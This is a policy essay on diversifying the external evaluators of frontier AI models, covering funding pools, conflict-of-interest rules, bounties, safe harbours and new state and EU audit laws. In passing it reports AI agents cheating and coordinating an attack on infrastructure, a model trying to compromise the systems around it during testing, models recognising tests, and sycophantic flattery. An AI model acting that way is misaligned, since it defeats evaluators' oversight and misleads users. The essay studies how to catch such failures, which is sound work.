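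The study's list of hazards is a bigger limitation for learning which failures go unfound. Casper and colleagues counted a finding as adverse only if it might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. This is a fair way to hold companies to their promises, because a company can't easily dismiss a risk it named itself, but it limits the study's adverse findings to the risks that companies listed.

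For example, the regional prejudice that testers found in Singapore's challenge fits none of the three categories OpenAI tracks. A finding like that is unlikely to be among the 211, however many people it offends or harms. Some of the other 909 findings were presumably reassuring or purely technical, but others may describe real harms that no framework covers. The study therefore doesn't show that only 19% of what outsiders found was bad.

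Companies might respond less often to harms outside their frameworks, because they have made no promises about those harms. Or they might respond more often, because a harm like flattery is easier to remove than a dangerous ability. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in less than a week, but users and the press found that problem, not an evaluation report, so it wouldn't count in this study.

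The headline figures also combine evaluators with very different access to developers. A government institute testing an unreleased model can phone the developer, while an academic may publish a paper that nobody at the company reads. The combined response rate of 14% could come from rates as different as 40% for government institutes and 5% for academics, which would suggest that responses depend on the evaluator's relationship with the company. It could also come from a rate of 14% for both groups, which would suggest that companies seldom respond, regardless of the evaluator.

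### Failures that appear only at scale

Perhaps users find so many failures simply because there are so many users. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, cites work arguing that companies can't anticipate during development every situation in which people will use a model. On this view, replacing the invited evaluators with other people would change little.

Users are more likely than invited evaluators to find rare failures because they hold far more conversations. Suppose a chatbot does something terrible once in a million ordinary conversations. A team that holds 10,000 such conversations before release has a 1% chance of seeing it, and ten teams together have about a 10% chance. Users holding 100 million conversations a day would run into it about 100 times on the first day.

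Testers don't have to imitate ordinary users. Suppose a failure occurs only with people in a mental health crisis, who account for one conversation in 1,000, and affects one in 1,000 of their conversations. The overall rate is one in a million, but a team that spent 10,000 conversations playing people in crisis would almost certainly see it. A failure that seems too rare to find without far more testing may therefore have been missed because of who was testing and what they chose to try.

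The known failures differ a lot in how easily a small team of testers could have found them. Wide use made the harm from Grok's images enormous, but a single tester could have found the problem by uploading a photograph. Some of OpenAI's own staff had sensed GPT-4o's flattery before release, so noticing it didn't take millions of people. The conversations in the Raine case reportedly went on for months. A tester with two weeks can't reproduce that by hand, though automated tests that simulate many sessions might come closer.

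The Hugging Face failure is the best example of one that depended on scale. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A tester who ran one agent at a time would probably have seen some cheating but no large, organised attack. To see the attack, an evaluator would have needed to run thousands of agents together for days, at enormous cost, and make the same mistakes in setting up the test.

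The break-in also depended on conditions that a tester of the finished product wouldn't meet. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the rate could be more than 100 times lower. If a model did this in one run out of 100 under the internal conditions, a tester would almost certainly see it within 500 runs. If ChatGPT's setup cut the rate to one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 500 runs would be only about 5%.

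Because models can recognise tests, which Apollo Research (2026) also warns about, users could end up finding failures that every kind of evaluator had missed. More varied evaluators might help a little if some wrote prompts that looked less like tests, but deeper access would probably help more.

### What known failures can't tell us

The nine failures are well-documented cases that involve different finders, and another choice of nine could give different counts for each group. The counts therefore don't show that users are better than evaluators at finding failures.

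Users also have more opportunity to find failures than outside evaluators do. Hundreds of millions of people can use the finished product for as long as they like. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. If an evaluator and a user each find one failure, the evaluator may have needed far less time.

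Publicity distorts the comparison further. The public is least likely to hear about an evaluator's best results, which are flaws that the company fixes before release. Suppose invited evaluators and users each find 20 serious failures. Users post all of theirs online, while companies fix 15 of the evaluators' before release without disclosing them. If the other five become public, the public record would show users finding four times as many failures as evaluators.

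Contracts can also hide failures that companies haven't fixed. GovAI warns that if an exit clause lets a developer withdraw from an assessment, the public may learn only that a review took place. Invited evaluators therefore find more failures than are published, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more.

The record of responses has a similar bias. Every failure in the first table led to some documented reaction, while Casper and colleagues found an adequate response to only 14% of significant findings. Publicity may get results, but this comparison doesn't show that it does, because failures that lead to lawsuits, withdrawals and investigations are easier to hear about and to document. Any list of famous cases will therefore make companies look more responsive than they are.

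The main limitation of these cases is that they include only failures somebody eventually found, so they leave out any that evaluators, users and journalists all missed. User reports can indicate what kinds of failure evaluators overlook, but only where users can recognise the harm. A job applicant who sees only their own rejection, for example, can't recognise it.

GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images show that serious failures can reach the public even when they are easy to find with ordinary access, though the nine cases can't show how often this happens. SecureBio, by contrast, found a flaw that users could hardly have found before release and that nobody would have wanted them to find afterwards.

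## Ways to widen the pool of evaluators

Adding more evaluators of the same kind barely widens the pool. The right remedy depends on what keeps other people or subjects out.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns and pays the evaluator | Leniency towards a client, preference for familiar evaluators | Views of risk that the assigner shares with the company |
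| Stricter conflict-of-interest rules | Hopes of a job or other business | Narrow choice of subjects |
| Broader bounties, safe harbours and shared reporting | Barriers to people without an invitation | Failures visible only inside the company |
| Graded vetting | Demands for credentials that the task doesn't need | Lack of money or time to take part |
| Paid places for affected groups, with a say over the tests | Harms that nobody else thinks of | Lack of access to internal models |

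### Letting someone else choose and pay

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluators away from companies. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex evaluations. An administrator would collect the money and hire the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it.

Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the people it affects and the evidence they need. A committee would discard plans that were technically weak or insecure, and compare prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company being evaluated could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator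 would make a binding decision.

The company would therefore lose some control over scope as well as payment.

An administrator could also draw evaluators by lot. An evaluator that can't influence its next assignment has little to gain from pleasing its current client. But a lottery needs several evaluators that can do the same job. If 12 organisations were divided evenly among six subjects, each subject would have only two, and a company would have a 50% chance of drawing the same evaluator again.

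The Gujarat experiment supports this general approach, although it changed assignment, payment and re-checks at the same time. Kalkar and colleagues also cite American precedents for an industry paying for its own oversight. Public companies must pay fees that help fund the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Neither precedent goes as far as the proposal, because public companies still choose their auditors and drug companies still run or commission the trials.

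Two of the fund's five accounts would do most to widen the pool. The first is a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking fixes, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The second would pay for shared methods, training and new entrants. It may matter more than the assignment rules, because newcomers can't win bids on experience they have had no chance to get.

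Even a small levy could pay for a lot of evaluation. As an invented example, suppose companies with combined revenue of $100 billion a year paid a levy of 0.1%, which would raise $100 million. The administrator could spend $60 million on 60 ordinary evaluations at $1 million each, put $15 million into the reserve, and spend $10 million on methods and new entrants. Re-checking a fifth of the work in each evaluation would take about $12 million of the reserve, leaving $3 million for incidents.

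A voluntary fund would be easier to start and to end. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals of decisions such as deleting a post. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board still depends on Meta for further contributions.

A compulsory fund could also fail to widen the pool of evaluators. If everyone on the allocation committee worries mainly about bioweapons, the committee will assign biology teams even if it is fully independent of the companies. The selection criteria include demonstrated competence and past performance, which are sensible but favour established evaluators.

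Under the proposed rules on pay, evaluators would receive money for reaching agreed milestones, and never more for finding more failures. This removes the temptation to inflate trivial flaws, but evaluators could still put in too little effort. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the body that licenses evaluators inspect a random sample of their work. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

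The proposal is weakest on publication. The company and the licensing body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator covered, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymized trends across evaluations. METR already publishes more than that about Anthropic, even after redactions. A guaranteed minimum is useful, provided companies don't treat it as a limit on what can be published.

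### Rotation and public disagreement

Rotating evaluators would create openings for newcomers, but each departing evaluator would take knowledge of the company's systems with it. A company with five evaluators could limit the loss by replacing one each year, so that each served five years and four of the five always knew the systems. The departing evaluator could also leave its successor a list of useful records, requests the company had refused and questions it had no time to pursue.

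Rotating evaluators won't help much if the same organisations keep changing places. Anthropic and OpenAI could swap their six embedded evaluators every year and appear to take rotation seriously without admitting anyone new.

In its September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be free to make their disagreements public. This is useful only if at least two of them examine the same question. OpenAI gave its first four embedded evaluators mostly different assignments, so they may have little to disagree about.

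A company could give two teams the same evidence and have each submit its conclusions to a third party before seeing the other's. This would cost nearly twice as much, so it makes sense mainly for findings that depend on judgement, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Before anyone knows the results, the contract should commit everyone to publishing both reports. If two independent teams each had a 50% chance of calling a safeguard adequate, a company that could choose which report to release would have a 75% chance of getting at least one favourable report.

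### Rules for the evaluators themselves

The open letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator. One of the letter's minimum conditions is that an embedded evaluator have no "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates. Accenture is a large customer and commercial partner of Anthropic, so Anthropic's first choice did not meet that condition.

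OpenAI lets Apollo Research talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, which falls short of the candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff that the letter calls for. The letter also calls for direct communication with the company's board and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Evaluators should have funding that makes them confident they would survive an unflattering report, which a pooled fund could provide.

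The letter has no legal force, and the forum presents its standard, AEF-1, as one way to make such conditions more precise. Under AEF-1, an evaluator completes a checklist about its independence, access and other terms. The checklist takes little effort and exposes details that a company might prefer to leave vague, but it reveals only the conflicts its questions cover.

Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who helps found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to evaluate the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job with equity and four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that a critical report would lose him later invitations. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The standard also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, so an honest evaluator would probably disclose all of this anyway,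 and the gaps mainly help someone who answers each question literally.

He also objects that AEF-1 can't address the pressure evaluators face to protect their future access, and that it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better disclosure would largely solve the donor problem but would do little about access, because readers already know that every evaluator wants to be invited back. A contract guaranteeing access for three years, which the company could end only for a listed breach, would help more.

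California has closed some of the other gaps for audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. From 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may take part in such an audit while seeking or negotiating a job with the company. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The first rule prohibits job talks like those the METR evaluator had with Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't have covered that assessment, because METR's work was voluntary.

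An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. Legislators removed that ban, so an auditor can accept a job offer from a company the day after auditing it. Some credit analysts inflated ratings before changing jobs, which suggests that removing the ban was a mistake.

Stricter rules shrink a pool of evaluators that is already small. If evaluators adopted the 48-month window that *PNAS* uses for disclosure and excluded everyone it covered, few people who understand very large training runs would remain. Evaluators could instead let recent employees explain where the records are, while other people score the tests and write the conclusions. This would keep their knowledge available, but it wouldn't bring in anyone with different ideas about what to test.

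### What the new laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires outside audits. California's SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has authorised a small pilot. In Europe, AI companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

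| Rule | Who selects the evaluator | For which risks | Must companies use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Catastrophic risks | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state approves IVOs, and a company may hire one | No particular risks named | No |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from registered auditors | Whatever other state laws cover | Only if another law requires an audit |
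| Connecticut pilot | The state approves up to five organisations | Risks in the state's standards | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Systemic risks | Signatories must, with exceptions |

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to have an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the act, and must list its staff and any conflicts of interest. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result.

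The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which includes following a framework that the company wrote itself. If the framework promises a weak test for biological misuse and the company runs that test properly, the auditor could find that it has complied.

Illinois also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of three listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon. A chatbot that encouraged 100 separate suicides wouldn't qualify. The law therefore gives companies a reason to hire more of the evaluators they already favour.

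The act also says that neither the company nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, but it doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a large customer like Accenture would be eligible to be the auditor. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days, but can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions. Read literally, the act may also allow redactions in the copy the attorney general can request, although another clause implies that the state may hold an unredacted one.

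California's SB 813 is broader in scope but less binding. A state agency must set criteria by the start of 2028 for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), which will propose their own tests and methods. Companies may pay the IVOs that assess them at market rates.

The working groups advising on those criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". It can and should invite them into the working groups, because otherwise people already in the evaluation field will decide what counts as expertise in evaluation.

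Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered companies a stronger incentive. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify models. These bodies' plans had to address named risks, including weapons, hacking, "malign persuasion" and models acting autonomously. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. This presumption would have drawn companies to certifiers, and probably to the least demanding ones. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

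Connecticut's pilot is the closest to what Kalkar and colleagues want, because it covers complete AI systems. The state's consumer protection department will approve up to five organisations, and a research institute will then evaluate the programme. But five is a low limit. If all five organisations specialised in hiring software, the state would learn little about medical chatbots.

The EU Code requires signatories to assess risks from weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a slightly broader list than the Illinois one. According to GovAI, it also requires them to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. Public calls could bring in evaluators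 a company has never heard of, but the company decides whether they are qualified.

Illinois, California and the EU all let the developer choose who evaluates a particular model. A bill in Ohio would let each licensed independent verification organization (IVO) choose which risks it assesses. IVOs might then cover a wider variety of risks than any fixed list would, though Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should choose the risks.

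### Making it easier to take part without an invitation

A company could widen the pool without waiting for a law by paying for more kinds of findings. A bounty for harmful conversations would need different rules from one for broken software. Evaluators could submit transcripts and the numbers of attempts and failures instead of a discrete fix, and people who know the subject could judge the submissions.

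Suppose a psychiatric nurse plays a suicidal patient in 50 conversations with a chatbot, and it discourages her from getting treatment in six of them. The observed failure rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. This result is easily enough to justify paying the nurse and having the company run 1,000 automated conversations.

The research on HackerOne's bounties gives some support for recruiting newcomers. The main drawback is that staff have to read more bad reports. To limit this, a company could ask newcomers for three transcripts before taking a full report, and let them submit only one report at a time until staff accept one.

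Even a generous bounty pays nothing to a person who works for 40 hours and finds no flaw. People with little spare time or money will therefore rarely take part, whatever the bounty's scope.

Safe harbours would protect people who test without an invitation. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep, because a company's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. The proposal would let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, and would give suspended researchers a way to appeal.

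A safe harbour costs the company little money, but it can shelter someone who only pretends to do research. It also protects the researcher only from the company that offers it. OpenAI can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges or that the owner of a website attacked by a hijacked agent won't sue.

Many people who find a flaw don't know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders use a standard form to report AI flaws, that companies run disclosure programmes covering much more than security, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. A shared system would help because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and someone who finds one may currently have to report it to each company separately, under different rules.

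The system would have to delay publication of dangerous flaws so that criminals couldn't use it to find ones to exploit. Reports could also be forgotten, so each entry should show whether the company has fixed the flaw, disputed it or not replied. If the system kept duplicate reports instead of merging them, researchers could use the overlap to estimate how many similar flaws remain undiscovered.

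### Clearance for dangerous material only

Companies could match their vetting to what a tester will see. They could skip vetting for people testing a public chatbot, and require an identity check and a short secrecy agreement from those testing an unreleased model through a chat window. Full security screening could apply to testers who see model weights, training records or working methods for extracting weapons information.

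Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body, or a contractor it trusts, run security checks on evaluators. This could reduce duplicated work. If six companies each vet the same 20 evaluators, they need 120 checks, while a shared system needs 20. A small organisation could also get clearance before any company had offered it work.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than the platforms decide which researchers qualify for access to large online platforms' internal data. The researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and a platform can propose other data that would serve the same purpose. An AI company could share records of user conversations in the same way, with researchers working in a secure environment that they can't copy files from.

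Under shared clearance, one bad decision admits the same person at every participating company, so a company should still be able to refuse someone on specific security grounds. If it has to record each refusal and the reason, an outsider can check whether it mainly refuses its critics.

### Paying affected groups and giving them a say

Open programmes tend to attract people who already like testing software. A company that wants people who use a screen reader, or who speak Khmer, will usually have to find and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a framework by their co-author Gabriella Waters for testing how accessible AI is. Its red teams include accessibility experts, disability advocates and people with disabilities, who test AI in homes, workplaces and public spaces as well as in laboratories.

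Participants also need some control over the test. Before testing began in Singapore's challenge, each country's experts voted on the biases that worried them. A group could go further by writing the definition of harm and the scoring guide, while an experienced evaluator ran the model. If the company overruled the group, it would have to publish its reasons. Without this control, a group might spend weeks collecting replies it considers degrading, only for the company's staff to mark them as harmless.

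This needn't cost much by AI companies' standards. Twenty people working 40 hours each at $75 an hour would cost $60,000, plus the experienced evaluator's time. Some of them would also need support, because provoking a model into insulting one's own group is stressful, as the South Korean study of regional stereotypes found.

A few people can't speak for everyone who shares their language or disability, and a company may be tempted to treat them as if they could. Deaf users who grew up signing, for example, may want different things from people who lost their hearing at 70. Recruiting through several organisations and changing the participants each year would help.

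### Five places and one open programme

Suppose a company can afford five outside evaluators and one programme open to the public. Its staff first propose two biology teams, a hacking firm and two alignment labs, all excellent, along with a public bounty for security flaws.

Before signing any contracts, the company should list the risk areas it wants evaluators to cover. It can start with its own ideas, then add problems from user complaints, lawsuits and incidents at other companies. It should also ask some outsiders, such as a patients' group and a trade union, to write their lists before seeing the company's. The way the company groups risks affects which areas seem to need more evaluators. If it splits biology into five rows and puts every everyday harm into one, biology will seem to need more. The company should therefore publish the suggestions it merged or rejected.

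Next, the company marks which evaluators could find a serious failure in each area. Evaluators shouldn't rate their own ability. The company could plant known flaws in a test model and see who finds them, or use the independent proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong evaluator has a 40% chance of finding a typical serious failure in its area, and one with some relevant skill has a 10% chance.

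The first plan leaves four of the seven areas empty. The company gives up its second biology team and second alignment lab, and offers one of the two freed places to a group of clinicians. It opens its bounty to any harm people can find in the public product, except those involving weapons.

The company reserves the last place for an evaluator it doesn't choose. A university or a licensing body could draw this evaluator at random from applicants who meet a published minimum standard. The company can object only by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification. The evaluator chooses its own subject, because otherwise it could only look for problems that someone had already put on the list. In this example, the evaluator drawn is a network of language communities.

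| Risk area | First plan | Chance of finding the failure | Revised plan | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Two biology teams | 64% | One biology team | 40% |
| Hacking | Hacking firm, with some help from both alignment labs and the bounty | 56% | Hacking firm, with some help from the alignment lab and the open programme | 51% |
| Deception and sabotage | Two alignment labs, with some help from the hacking firm | 68% | One alignment lab, with some help from the hacking firm | 46% |
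| People in crisis | Nobody | 0% | Clinicians, with some help from the open programme | 46% |
| Medical and legal advice | Nobody | 0% | Some help from the clinicians and the open programme | 19% |
| Discrimination | Nobody | 0% | Some help from the language network and the open programme | 19% |
| Languages other than English | Nobody | 0% | Language network, with some help from the open programme | 46% |

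If the model has one serious failure in each area, the first plan finds 1.9 of the seven on average and the revised plan finds 2.7. But the revised plan does worse in the three most dangerous areas. The first plan is better if a failure in one of those areas is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a failure in one of the other four.

The company's own staff change this calculation. If they are equivalent to three strong evaluators in each of the three dangerous areas and don't cover the others, they will find most of the failures that the dropped evaluators would have found. The first plan is then better only if failures in the dangerous areas are at least about 12 times as harmful as failures elsewhere. A company that believes this, as it reasonably could, should pay for a sixth place and a second biology team rather than give up the clinicians.

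After the evaluations, the company publishes what each evaluator did. Part of the table might look like this:

| Risk area | Who looked | What the company refused | What it redacted | What nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biology team, 3 weeks | Nothing | A method for getting round the safeguards | Work in a real laboratory |
| Deception and sabotage | Alignment lab, 4 months | Records of two training runs | Evidence for one conclusion | Smaller internal models |
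| People in crisis | Clinicians, 6 weeks | Anonymised user conversations | Nothing | Conversations lasting months |
| Discrimination | Language network and open programme | Records from employers' hiring software | Nothing | Actual hiring decisions |

This table lets readers distinguish subjects that nobody tested from those where an evaluator looked and found nothing, and it shows where the company withheld evidence. The evaluators should fill in the columns on refusals and redactions, since the company has a reason to leave things out. The table will probably embarrass the company more than a page of logos would, and some companies won't publish it unless a law or a large customer requires it.

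### Leaks, weak reports and diversity for show

Adding evaluators raises the risk of a leak if they have access to secrets. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% for ten people and nearly 10% for 100. But the pool can grow without more people seeing secrets. In the worked example, the clinicians and the language network can do nearly all their work through a chat window, and the revised plan reduces the number of biology teams that see dangerous material.

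Weak reports are a more likely problem. A clinician may mistake a random error for a pattern, or a language group may test an outdated model. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting several organisations work as a consortium, with one of them accountable for the result, so an experienced evaluator could check a newcomer's methods. Companies could also dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators, and unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. The experienced partner shouldn't have the power to change the newcomer's subject, or the consortium's reports will soon cover only what that partner usually covers.

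Companies can say that they can't find enough qualified evaluators, which is true for reviewing a large training run but not for testing how a chatbot treats a frightened patient. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so clinicians wouldn't have to show that they could also assess hacking. Setting up a relationship between an evaluator and a company also takes time, so GovAI suggests standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company. These would help small organisations most, because they are least able to spend two months negotiating with a large company's lawyers.

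The hardest objection to answer is that a company can easily include diverse evaluators just for show. It could invite a disability group after finalizing the list of risks, give them one afternoon with the model, and list the group in the system card. That might even make the public trust an evaluation that the group barely influenced.

Outsiders can check for this by asking when the group joined, whether it had a budget, whether it wrote any of the scoring rules, and how many serious problems it found that nobody else did. A group can't find much in an afternoon, so a company shouldn't drop it for a low count that the company caused. But if the group had six weeks, good access and control over its tests two years in a row, and still found nothing that the other evaluators had missed, the company should give its place to someone else.
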